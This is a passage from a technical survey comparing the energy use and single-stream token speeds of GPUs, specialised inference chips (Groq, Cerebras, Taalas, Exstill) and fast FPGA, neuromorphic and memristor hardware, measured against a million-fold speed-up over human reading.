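Adiabatic circuits have long shown large energy savings in simulations. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that adiabatic versions of standard circuits could use about a tenth of the usual switching energy. In other simulations, 16-bit multipliers that recovered their charge at 1 GHz were 5 to 10 times more efficient than ordinary ones but took two to three times longer to produce a result.

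Working hardware has saved much less. In August 2025, Vaire tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a built-in power supply whose voltage swings back and forth. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that an ordinary circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the chip's adder, which is also a saving of about 30 percent. The article also reports that the chip handled data at 500 MHz.

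Ice River was a modest test of the idea. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, with only adders and circuits that shift bits. The second chip was to focus on the logic. Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times more efficient than existing ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's early chips as a proof of concept.

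### Energy per multiply-accumulate

The multiply-accumulate serves as a common unit for comparing the physical minimum with brains and chips. In the brain estimates, each signal arriving at a synapse counts as one multiply-accumulate. The limit from Ho and colleagues is converted from 4-bit operations to 8-bit multiply-accumulates.

| Case | Joules per multiply-accumulate | Multiple of the minimum |
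|---|---|---|
| Erasing two 8-bit inputs at the Landauer limit | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 |
| Cannell's minimum for an analog 8-bit multiplication | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 20,000 |
| Limit for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 37,000 |
| Brain, Yudkowsky's figure | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 330,000 |
| Brain, 20 watts and Carlsmith's 10¹³–10¹⁵ signals a second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² | 440,000–44 million |
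| Present silicon | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 million |

The value for present silicon, 246 femtojoules, is a working figure. The bare circuit for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate uses about 100 femtojoules in a 7-nanometre process, according to *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026). An entire H100 uses about 1,400 femtojoules for each 16-bit multiply-accumulate. Reading a single 8-bit weight from external memory takes another 56,000 femtojoules, so a chip comes close to the working figure only if it stores its weights nearby or uses each one many times.

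Silicon's arithmetic is thus already about as efficient as the brain's, within the wide uncertainty about what the brain does. Conventional chips could improve on the working figure by a factor of about 150. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, as Cannell estimates, the arithmetic for a million-fold speed-up on these improved chips would take about 170 kilowatts instead of his 10 megawatts.

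Below that level, the obstacles are serious, but they are mostly engineering problems. Switches that work at a millivolt would cut energy losses in wires without requiring slower steps, but no one can yet manufacture them at scale. Reversible circuits could in principle reduce energy use much further, but they save the least energy at the speeds a million-fold speed-up needs.

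## How fast today's chips run language models

A chip running a language model for a single user spends very little of its time on arithmetic. It has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, and if several chips share the model, they also have to exchange results many times per token. On ordinary GPUs, software adds further delays. The fastest machines now on the market shorten all these delays and generate thousands of tokens a second.

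### Where the time for one token goes

A GPU keeps a large model's weights in stacks of memory chips beside the processor, because the processor has room for only a small part of them. For each token, the GPU fetches all the weights it needs, uses each one for a single multiply-accumulate, and then fetches them again for the next token.

A chip reads a prompt more efficiently than it writes an answer because the whole prompt is available from the start. It can process many tokens together and use each weight many times after loading it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that arithmetic therefore limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory limits how fast it writes an answer.

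Writing also slows down as the text gets longer. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, which its attention steps need, and it has to read them all back each time it writes a new token. Patel and Singh calculate that these results take up half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. After 128,000 tokens they would take up 17 gigabytes, more than the weights themselves, which take up 16 gigabytes.

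Researchers at NVIDIA combined these delays in a formula. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate the time per token as

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

Only the longer of the first two times matters, because a chip can fetch the next weights while it calculates with the ones it already has. Chips spend the waiting time exchanging results, and can do nothing else until they finish.

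Llama 3 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers and takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Suppose 128 chips share the model, and each reads 4 trillion bytes and performs 2,250 trillion operations a second, roughly like a current NVIDIA GPU. Davies and colleagues assume that the chips exchange data three times per layer, and that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds.

- Memory: 405 billion bytes ÷ (128 × 4 trillion) = 0.79 milliseconds
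- Arithmetic: 810 billion operations ÷ (128 × 2,250 trillion) = 0.003 milliseconds
- Waiting: 126 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 milliseconds

The arithmetic time doesn't add to the total because it is shorter than the memory time. That leaves 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens a second. The study's own results for this setup are 743 to 776 tokens a second, depending on how long the text already is. The arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2 percent of the time.

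### What faster memory can achieve

The study applies the formula to three models. With 4,000 tokens of earlier text, it gives these speeds for a single user:

| Chips | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 486 | 86 | 52 |
| 32 | 1,200 | 290 | 196 |
| 128 | 2,100 | 776 | 661 |

The figures for DeepSeek-V3 are probably too low. Most of its layers contain 256 experts, and the formula counts the time to read all of them, but a single stream could read only the eight that each token uses.

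Davies and colleagues then replace the memory with faster kinds, including next-generation stacked memory, memory placed directly on top of the processor, and memory built into the processor. These raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second, even with 128,000 tokens of earlier text. They conclude that hardware can easily pass 2,000 tokens a second, but that reaching 10,000 will take smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

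If reading memory took no time, Llama 3 405B would still spend 0.57 milliseconds per token waiting for exchanges, which would limit it to about 1,760 tokens a second. At 10,000 tokens a second, each token would have 100 microseconds, so the 378 exchanges could take at most 265 nanoseconds each on average, even if no time went to reading the weights.

Maximizing speed for one user also greatly reduces the total number of tokens the chips produce. The 128 chips that generate 2,100 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3 70B could instead serve nearly 20,000 users at 42 tokens a second each. Lowering the single user's speed slightly, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, lets the chips serve enough other users to produce almost 30 times as many tokens per watt.

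### How long an exchange takes

These results are much higher than the maximum of 234 tokens a second that Erdil's formula gave for Llama 3 70B on H100s. Part of the difference is that Erdil assumed two bytes per weight instead of one, but most of it comes from the time assumed for exchanges between chips. In Erdil's formula, exchanges take longer as more chips join, and with 128 chips they would add 6.6 milliseconds per token. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange for any large group of chips, which adds only 0.36 milliseconds per token. They base this assumption on the fastest links demonstrated on other hardware.

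Measurements on current GPUs are closer to Erdil's estimate of the time spent on exchanges between chips than to that of Davies and colleagues. Taneja and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. One H200 took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43, so eight times the hardware made the model only 1.9 times faster. On eight chips, exchanges took up 30 percent of the time, or 13.4 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. Erdil's formula predicts 14.6 microseconds, while Davies and colleagues assume only 0.6 microseconds for a group this small.

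Chips spend much of each exchange on checks rather than on moving data. Before they can add up their partial results, each has to confirm that the others have finished, and afterwards they may have to confirm that every chip has read the data. Taneja and colleagues found that these checks take 32 to 62 percent of the exchange time when the amount of data is small. Their method skips most of the checks. It starts fetching the data without confirming that the other chips are ready, then repeats the exchange if they weren't. This cut the time per exchange by up to 52 percent and made the model 18.6 percent faster.

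The figure of 750 tokens a second for a 405-billion-weight model is therefore a limit for well-designed hardware with current memory, and ordinary GPU servers would be much slower. The study also leaves out software delays, which can be larger than all the other delays.

### An H100 at 27 percent

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured how much of its memory bandwidth a GPU uses when generating text for one user. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs, using PyTorch, a standard software package.

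On one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, an H100 generated a token every 14.8 milliseconds, or 67 tokens a second. Reading the data would take 3.9 milliseconds at the chip's rated bandwidth, so the H100 reached 27 percent of that bandwidth. The L4, a cheaper GPU whose memory is an eleventh as fast, reached 81 percent of its own. As a result, the H100 was only about four times faster than the L4.

Chen blames the time the main processor needs to launch each of the many small programs in a forward pass. On a slow GPU, each launch happens while the previous program is still waiting for memory, but a fast GPU finishes that program sooner and sits idle until the next launch. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of launches once and had the GPU replay it without the main processor. This made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster.

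The test supports the explanation for only part of the gap. The H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds per token, so the replay removed about 3 of the 11 milliseconds that memory doesn't account for. Most of the rest is also avoidable. Spector and colleagues' single-kernel program ran a model with 1.2 billion weights in under a millisecond on an H100. Reading those weights at two bytes each takes about 0.7 milliseconds, so the program used more than 70 percent of the bandwidth.

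Newer GPUs have the same problem. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, timed seven models on an NVIDIA B300, an improved version of the B200, with vLLM, a common program for serving models. The smallest had a sixteenth as many weights as the largest but was only about three times faster. Their measurements lie close to a straight line:

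time per token = 1.1 milliseconds + 0.17 milliseconds per gigabyte of weights

The slope is close to the 0.125 milliseconds that the B300 takes to read a gigabyte at its rated bandwidth. The 1.1 milliseconds is the time a token would take if the model had no weights, and it would limit any model to about 900 tokens a second. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute this delay to the layers of software and programmable circuits that let a GPU run any model. They infer this from the shape of the line and did not time the individual steps. They also work for Exstill, which is designing a rival chip.

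### Weights in on-chip memory

The most direct way to shorten the memory time is to keep all the weights on the processor, in the fast memory that GPUs use only for caches. Groq built its chips this way, and NVIDIA took over the design in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. The current version, the Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and no external memory, and the whole rack can read 40,000 trillion bytes a second. That is about 156 trillion bytes a second per chip, 47 times the rate of an H100.

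Unlike ordinary processors, the chips have no caches and do not predict which instruction comes next. The software that prepares a model schedules in advance what every circuit will do at every clock tick. Because this schedule fixes when data will arrive at each chip, the chips can skip much of the checking that slows exchanges between GPUs. A message from one chip to another takes 350 nanoseconds.

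The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the LPX running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, at 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of earlier text. The fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favors the LPX, which handled one request at a time on a private service that hadn't yet opened, while the other services were handling many customers. However, testing one request at a time is the right way to measure the speed of a single stream. NVIDIA also showed the same model running at 10,996 tokens a second on stage, a figure its speaker called "self-reported".

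At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes 291 microseconds. Gemma's weights fill about 62 chips at one byte per weight, and each chip can read its entire memory in 3.2 microseconds. If all 62 read at once, reading memory would take about 1 percent of the time per token. If each chip held different layers and they had to take turns, it would take 200 of the 291 microseconds. The speed of such a machine therefore depends heavily on how engineers divide the model among the chips. Splitting every layer across many chips shortens the reading but requires more exchanges of data between them.

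The main disadvantage is memory capacity. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 of these chips, or eight racks, not counting the memory for earlier text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe two ways NVIDIA offers to deal with this. The LPX can run only the feed-forward part of each layer and leave attention to GPUs, although every token then has to travel back and forth between them. It can also run the small model in speculative decoding. For models with two trillion weights, NVIDIA projects about 400 tokens a second per user.

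Better manufacturing won't solve the capacity problem quickly. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite an estimate by Google engineers that moving from 7-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes fit only about 13 percent more on-chip memory into the same area.

### Wafer-sized chips

Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece. Its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres, 54 times the area of the largest chip that manufacturers can print in one go.

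A chip that large has room for far more memory, and signals between its parts stay on the silicon. In the NVIDIA study, Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange across a hypothetical wafer takes 0.8 microseconds, about half as long as one between separate chips. For Llama 3 405B, that would raise the limit set by waiting from about 1,760 to 3,300 tokens a second. But their wafer holds only 11 gigabytes, so the model would need dozens of them.

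Liu and colleagues, who compared their own hardware design with existing machines, put the WSE-3 at 2,940 tokens a second on GPT-oss 120B. They took the figure from published reports and adjusted it to match Cerebras's public cloud service, so it is probably the speed one user sees. This is about twice as fast as Cerebras's earlier demonstration with a 70-billion-weight model. GPT-oss has more weights but uses only a few of its experts at a time, so it needs less computation per token.

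In the same comparison, an H100 generated 45 tokens a second. The Cerebras system was 65 times faster but drew 23 kilowatts, compared with 1.3 for the H100 server.

### Models built into the circuits

In a hardwired model, the weights are part of the circuit, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. The start-up Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1, for Llama 3.1 8B. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, the company reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each. A GPU that stored the same weights at one byte each would have to read 136 trillion bytes a second to match that speed, which is 40 times the H100's bandwidth.

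The HC1 takes 59 microseconds per token, or 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. The model fits on a single 815-square-millimetre chip, made with a 6-nanometre process, so the HC1 never has to wait to exchange data with other chips.

To fit the model onto one chip, Taalas stores the weights with only 3 or 6 bits each, which it acknowledges makes the answers somewhat worse. Manohararajah and Thangarasa used the company's public service to estimate how much worse. They had the HC1 continue the openings of public documents and counted how often it chose a different token from the original model. They then compared this count with those for 35 compressed versions of the model whose quality they had already measured. By this estimate, the HC1 predicts text 14.6 percent less well than the original, about as well as a typical model with 1.7 billion weights. Manohararajah and Thangarasa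 are competitors of Taalas and their method is indirect, but if they are right, some of the HC1's speed comes from running what is in effect a smaller model.

The other drawback is that each new model needs a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months. In the meantime, customers can make only small adjustments to the existing model's behaviour.

In August 2026, the chipmaker AMD signed an agreement to buy Taalas (Davison, 2026, *AMD buys Taalas to advance AI inference*). Hardwiring is attractive because it avoids the limited bandwidth and power use of external memory, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*. AMD plans to combine the technology with its own processors and GPUs, and Taalas is preparing a chip for larger models, according to a Korean report by 권 (2026), *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

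Single-stream measurements don't support Taalas's statement, repeated in the same report, that its chips can produce results thousands of times faster than GPUs. The HC1 is about 250 times faster than Chen's H100 with standard software, 46 times faster than the H200 with software written for speed, and 24 times faster than eight H200s.

Google has reportedly considered hardwiring too. *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip* (James, 2026) describes a chip that would build part of the architecture of Google's Gemini models into the silicon. An earlier version of the project would have included the weights. Leaving them out means Google could load a new Gemini model onto the same chip, as long as the architecture stayed the same. Its engineers expect 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as on Google's latest TPUs, but this measures energy efficiency, not the speed of a single stream.

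### A quarter of a million tokens a second

Liu and colleagues calculate that their Hardwired-Neurons processor would run GPT-oss 120B at 249,960 tokens a second on 16 chips. This is the highest speed in the recent literature, but no one has built the processor.

Liu and colleagues' design takes advantage of the model's 4-bit weights, each of which can have only 16 values. An ordinary circuit for one of the model's neurons would need 2,880 multipliers, one for each input. In their circuit, each input is wired to one of 16 groups according to its weight. The pattern of wires therefore stores the weights. The circuit adds up the inputs in each group and then multiplies each total once, so the neuron needs only 16 multipliers.

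Putting the weights in a few upper layers of wiring also makes the chips cheaper, because all 16 can share most of their photomasks, the stencils that manufacturers use to print chips. Hardwiring the model in the obvious way would require more than 200 different chips and about $6 billion worth of photomasks. Designing and making the first set of 16 would cost an estimated $184 million, and an updated model with the same architecture would cost $44 million.

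The figure of 249,960 tokens a second is the total for 216 texts, one in each of the processor's stages. Each text gets about 1,157 tokens a second. A token therefore takes 0.86 milliseconds to pass through all the stages, or 4 microseconds per stage, and would take nearly as long if the processor ran only one text.

On a single text, the WSE-3 would probably be about 2.5 times faster than the processor Liu and colleagues designed. They describe their processor as 85 times faster than the WSE-3, but they compare its total speed across 216 texts with what is probably the WSE-3's speed on one.

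A second unbuilt design comes from software that searches automatically for good chip layouts. *From LLM to Silicon* (Ganti and Xu, 2026) estimates that this chip, designed for a 3-nanometre process, would run Llama 3.1 8B at 29,809 tokens a second. The estimate is the lowest of three maximum speeds, set by arithmetic, memory and the connections between parts of the chip. It is best read as an optimistic upper limit. Unlike the NVIDIA formula, it includes no waiting time, and its arithmetic limit can include a gain of up to two times from speculative decoding. The weights would also take up 15 gigabytes of on-chip memory, 30 times as much as a Groq chip has.

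### Exstill's design and the energy of arithmetic

Exstill's chip, which also exists only as a design, falls between a Groq chip and a hardwired one. Its circuits fit one model architecture exactly, but the weights are stored in on-chip memory, so the owner can replace them. The company used software to compare more than 10 million combinations of chip and model, using detailed simulations of the circuits.

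Manohararajah and Thangarasa first used it to find a chip for Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. They estimate this chip would take 57 microseconds per token, while a B300 takes 2.15 milliseconds. Both run the same model, so the 38-fold difference comes from the hardware and software alone. They then let the software change the model too, while keeping its quality the same. The resulting chip would generate 19,921 tokens a second for each of twelve users at once, using 125 watts. A larger version for a model with 4 billion weights would generate 13,998 tokens a second for each of four users.

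They expect carefully written software for the B300 to cut its disadvantage roughly in half. Their chip would still be about 20 times faster for a single user, if the finished hardware performs as simulated.

The design work also produced the figure of 246 femtojoules for one multiply-accumulate on present silicon. Manohararajah and Thangarasa laid out a standard circuit for 8-bit numbers, including all its wires, in a 5-nanometre process. They then simulated it on data from a real model and counted every voltage change, including the brief false ones before a signal settles. The figure therefore comes from a detailed simulation, not a measurement of a physical chip. It includes the energy for multiplying, adding to the running sum and rounding, but not for fetching the numbers.

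From this they calculate the least energy that a token could take on such circuits. With 16,000 tokens of earlier text, Qwen3-1.7B needs 1.72 billion multiply-accumulates for its weights and 1.88 billion for attention:

3.6 billion × 246 femtojoules = 0.89 millijoules

The B300 used 994 millijoules per token for one user, 1,120 times the minimum. With 16 users sharing the chip, it used 347 millijoules per token, 391 times the minimum, but each user waited three times as long for each token.

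| Hardware running Qwen3-1.7B | Time per token | Energy per token | Multiple of the arithmetic's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, one user (measured) | 2.15 ms | 994 mJ | 1,120 |
| B300, 16 users (measured) | 6.35 ms | 347 mJ | 391 |
| Exstill chip, one user (estimated) | 0.057 ms | 3.0 mJ | 3.4 |

Manohararajah and Thangarasa call the 0.89 millijoules a floor, but it applies only to this model on this kind of circuit. Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips is about 150 times lower. Still, the comparison shows how much of a GPU's energy goes to things other than arithmetic. The B300 drew 461 watts while serving one user. If all of that power had gone into arithmetic, each token would have taken 1.9 microseconds, or about 520,000 tokens a second.

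### Single-stream speeds compared

People read about 4 to 7 tokens a second, and the table divides each machine's speed by both ends of that range. "Measured" means someone timed working hardware. The table lists the maker's own figures for working hardware separately. "Estimated" speeds come from calculations or simulations.

| Hardware | Weights in the model | Tokens a second, one stream | Multiple of human reading speed | Basis |
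|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, standard software | 7 billion | 67 | 10–17 | Measured |
| One H200, software written for speed | 8 billion | 366 | 52–92 | Measured |
| B300, standard software | 1.7 billion | 465 | 66–116 | Measured |
| Eight H200s, software written for speed | 8 billion | 699 | 100–175 | Measured |
| 128 chips with current memory (NVIDIA study) | 405 billion | 750 | 107–188 | Estimated |
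| Hardwired-Neurons processor | 120 billion | 1,157 | 165–289 | Estimated |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 120 billion | 2,940 | 420–735 | Measured |
| Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | 490–858 | Measured |
| Groq 3 LPX, stage demonstration | 31 billion | 10,996 | 1,570–2,750 | Maker's figure |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 17,000 | 2,430–4,250 | Maker's figure |
| Exstill chip | 1.7 billion | 19,921 | 2,850–4,980 | Estimated |
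| Ganti and Xu's chip | 8 billion | 29,809 | 4,260–7,450 | Estimated |

The HC1, the fastest machine that exists, would have to be 240 to 410 times faster to generate text a million times faster than people read. It runs a small model, and no machine in the table comes close to its speed with a large one. The WSE-3 and the LPX run more capable models at a fifth of the HC1's speed or less, and would have to be roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times faster to reach the same target.

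## Devices faster than ordinary digital chips

The HC1 is still hundreds of times too slow for a million-fold speed-up. Other hardware already finishes each pass through a neural network in nanoseconds, but the networks are tiny.

Most of this hardware doesn't get its speed from faster switches. Nikonov and Young (2019), in *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits*, calculated the speed of more than a dozen components that could serve as artificial neurons or synapses. An ordinary transistor took 0.5 picoseconds to switch, not counting the delay from its wires, and none of the alternatives was faster. Memory cells made of metal oxides took 204 picoseconds, and magnetic switches took 500 to 900.

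The comparison leaves out optical and superconducting circuits, which can perform each step faster. The other designs save time mainly by giving every weight its own place in the circuit, so the hardware never has to fetch it from memory.

### Networks that select particle collisions

Bunches of protons meet 40 million times a second at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. CMS, one of its detectors, can store only about 1,000 of these events a second. The first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, has four microseconds to accept or reject each event. It runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA contains many small lookup tables, each of which stores the correct output for every combination of a few input bits.

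One part of the trigger is AXOL1TL, a neural network that flags unusual collisions. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes its input as 57 numbers, three for each of up to 19 objects such as muons and jets (sprays of particles). Physicists trained the network on ordinary collisions to compress these numbers into eight and then reconstruct the originals, so a collision that it reconstructs badly is probably unusual.

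To save time, the first version ran only the compressing half and summed the squares of the eight numbers to get its score. It had to finish within 50 nanoseconds, or two clock cycles according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Gandrakota estimates that when the network selects 1,000 events a second, it makes the trigger 46 percent more efficient at catching one rare decay of the Higgs boson.

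These networks are now in regular use. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that CMS has moved to a fifth version of AXOL1TL, which also runs the half of the network that reconstructs the input. ATLAS, another detector at the collider, has its own network, GELATO. It must finish within 25 nanoseconds, according to *DECADE* (2025), and so far it selects only one event a second at the first stage, compared with a target of 500.

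At a million times human speed, a quick judgement would take 500 nanoseconds. AXOL1TL takes a tenth of that because engineers lay out the whole network as a circuit, as *da4ml* (2025) explains. Data from a new collision can enter every 25 nanoseconds, while data from earlier ones is still passing through. This is a very small version of the design with one multiplier for every connection. Because the weights never change, the circuits can be simpler than general multipliers. Multiplying by zero needs no circuit, and multiplying by four only shifts the binary digits.

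*DECADE* shows how much the layout matters. It describes a small program made of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests, not a neural network). The program took 150 microseconds on one thread of a 2.4 GHz Intel processor and would take an estimated 8 nanoseconds on a 250 MHz FPGA. The FPGA would be almost 19,000 times faster despite its slower clock, because it needs two clock ticks where the processor needs 360,000.

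FPGAs can also recognize handwritten digits, a task that people do. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (Guo, 2025) lists a network that does this with 95.7 percent accuracy in 17 nanoseconds. In a primate's brain, signals from the eye need about 100 milliseconds just to reach the areas that respond to particular objects. The speed-up factor on this task is therefore at least several million. But recognizing a digit takes very few sequential steps, and the network can't do anything else.

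### Why these networks stay small

The digit network replaces whole neurons with lookup tables, which is fast, but the tables grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with F inputs of b bits each needs a table with 2^(b × F) entries. Six 2-bit inputs require 4,096 entries, and twelve require nearly 17 million. The brain's neurons have 1,000 inputs or more.

Designers keep the tables small by giving each neuron only a few inputs or by splitting its table. Two tables with three inputs each, plus a third that combines their results, need 192 entries instead of 4,096. But the split neuron can't compute everything the full table could, and its tables still grow exponentially if each one takes more inputs.

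Networks that use ordinary multiplication grow more slowly, but chip space still limits their size. *DECADE* puts the allowance for AXOL1TL and GELATO at about 30,000 lookup tables each, enough for a few thousand weights if each weight takes around ten tables. *Ultra Fast Calorimeter Simulation with Generative Machine Learning on FPGAs* (2026) describes a larger network that generates simulated detector signals. It would use 85 percent of a large FPGA's lookup tables, about 1.5 million, and take about 12 microseconds per pass.

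Larger networks also tend to be slower. *Design and FPGA Implementation of WOMBAT* (2025) tested networks that identify jets from Higgs bosons for the CMS trigger. The networks had to finish within 87.5 nanoseconds, but one took 150 nanoseconds and another took 350.

Better design can recover some of the lost time. In *Ultra Fast Transformers on FPGAs for Particle Physics Experiments*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran a small transformer in just under two microseconds. In *Sub-microsecond Transformers for Jet Tagging on FPGAs*, Laatu, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut the time for a similar task to around 100 nanoseconds. A million-fold speed-up over human reading allows 140 to 250 nanoseconds per token. That transformer can already finish a pass within this limit, but it classifies particle jets and is far too small to write text.

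Splitting a larger network across several chips would add communication delays. A message between two of Groq's chips takes 350 nanoseconds, seven times the time limit for AXOL1TL's entire computation.

### Circuits that imitate neurons in fast motion

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge and slowly leaks it. A capacitor connected to a resistor does the same, at a pace set by the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. With a small enough capacitor, the circuit behaves like a sped-up neuron. Its voltage follows the same equations as the neuron's, so it doesn't need to calculate that voltage step by step.

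BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, uses such circuits. *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks* (Kungl, Schmitt and colleagues, 2019) describes a 20-centimetre wafer with 384 chips, each with 512 neuron circuits and 220 synapses per neuron, for a total of nearly 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. The circuits run 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a process that takes 10 milliseconds in a brain takes one microsecond on the wafer. In principle, a bigger network takes no longer to run, because all its neurons work at once.

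Kungl and colleagues trained a network of 208 neurons to distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1, 4 and 7 in images of 144 pixels. Another 400 neurons supplied the random noise that the method needs. The network misclassified 4.45 percent of the test images, compared with 3.89 percent for a similar network in software.

The wafer processed each image for the equivalent of half a second of biological time, which took 50 microseconds. But classifying all 4,125 test images took ten seconds, or 2.4 milliseconds each. The net speed-up was only 210-fold, and it fell to 100-fold in another experiment that included training. Most of the extra time went into setting up the hardware and moving data between it and an ordinary computer.

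The other obstacle is variation between circuits. No two analog neurons are manufactured exactly alike, and those on the wafer still differed after calibration. Training on the hardware itself compensated for much of this variation. Kungl and colleagues could also use only a small working area of the wafer, and their largest network occupied 28 of the 384 chips.

The neurons in the next version, BrainScaleS-2, run 1,000 times faster than biological ones, down from 10,000 times in the older system. In 2022, Benjamin Cramer and colleagues reported that BrainScaleS-2 could classify up to 85,000 images of handwritten digits a second, or one every 12 microseconds. That is 200 times as many as the older system could classify, even though the newer circuits are a tenth as fast, because much less time went into moving data.

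To reach a factor of a million, the original BrainScaleS circuits would have to be another 100 times faster. The links between chips would also have to carry 100 times as many spikes per second. Smaller capacitors would speed up the neurons but not the links.

### Weights made of memristors

A grid of memristors can store a matrix and multiply by it in the same place. Each row of the grid is a wire that carries an input voltage, and each column is a wire that collects current. A memristor connects each row to each column. By Ohm's law, the current through it is the voltage multiplied by its conductance (the inverse of resistance), so the conductance acts as the weight. The currents add up in the column wire, which replaces the adder tree.

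*Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that combines such a grid with fast analog neurons. It has about 443,000 weights and recognizes 11 hand and arm gestures from a camera that reports changes in brightness. The researchers replayed 1.5-second samples from an existing collection of gesture recordings 50,000 times faster, so that each took 30 microseconds. The neuron circuits added a delay of 14.3 microseconds, for a total of 44.3 microseconds and a net speed-up of about 34,000 times.

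The network identified 93.06 percent of the gestures correctly, compared with 98.26 percent in software. Only its last layer, which has 1,320 weights, or 0.3 percent of the total, ran on the chip. A computer simulated the other layers using measurements from the hardware. The result is good evidence that the circuits work at this speed, but it doesn't show that a chip could hold the whole network.

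The neuron circuits limited the system's speed. In simulations, a signal crossed the memristor grid in 150 picoseconds, almost 100,000 times faster than the neuron circuits responded. Wang and colleagues used an old 180-nanometre process and deliberately slow neurons. They estimate that the grid could carry spikes as short as 267 picoseconds, and they project a latency of 38 nanoseconds with much faster neurons, which no one has built.

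Accuracy may be harder to improve than speed. About 5.5 percent of the memristors were stuck at a low conductance, and the rest missed their intended values by varying amounts. Wang and colleagues expect a commercial factory to produce fewer stuck memristors but don't expect the variation to shrink much.

Larger grids also lose some of the voltage along their wires, which distorts the sums. Most designs must then convert each column's result into a digital number. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) notes that amplifiers and converters use most of the energy in analog systems. A bigger grid spreads that energy over more multiplications, but its sums stay accurate only if its devices are precise enough.

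### MIT's proton-based synapses

In July 2022, MIT announced an artificial synapse that Zewe (2022), in *New hardware offers faster computation for artificial intelligence, with much less energy*, described as "about 1 million times faster than the synapses in the human brain". In the accompanying paper, *Nanosecond protonic programmable resistors for analog deep learning*, Onen, Emond and colleagues (2022) make the more cautious claim that the device is at least 10,000 times as fast as a biological synapse.

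The device stores a weight as the conductance of a thin channel of tungsten oxide. A voltage pulse pushes protons into the channel through a layer of glass, which raises the conductance, and a reverse pulse pulls them out. Protons normally move through this glass slowly because each hop requires about 0.4 electronvolts, some 15 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. Onen and colleagues applied up to 10 volts across 10 nanometres of glass. A field that strong almost removes the barrier, and pulses of 5 nanoseconds were enough to change the weight.

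In tests, individual devices received 1,000 pulses in one direction and 1,000 in the other. Their conductance changed in nearly equal steps over a 20-fold range, which is useful for training. Each pulse used about 2.5 femtojoules, compared with about 10 for a change of state in a human synapse.

The 5 nanoseconds matters for learning because it is the time to adjust one weight, not the time to use the weight in a calculation. Onen and colleagues measured the conductance for about a second after every pulse, and they didn't connect the devices into a network.

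Reading the device quickly is also difficult, because at its base resistance of 88 megohms, the 0.1 volts used for reading drives a current of only about seven electrons per nanosecond. That number varies randomly by two or three, so a single device can't give a precise reading in a nanosecond. Adding the currents of a thousand devices would reduce the relative error to about 1 percent, and a higher reading voltage would help too.

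The writing voltage is another problem, because ordinary chips run on less than a volt. At the same voltage, signs of trouble appeared with pulses longer than 40 nanoseconds, and 90-nanosecond pulses destroyed the device.

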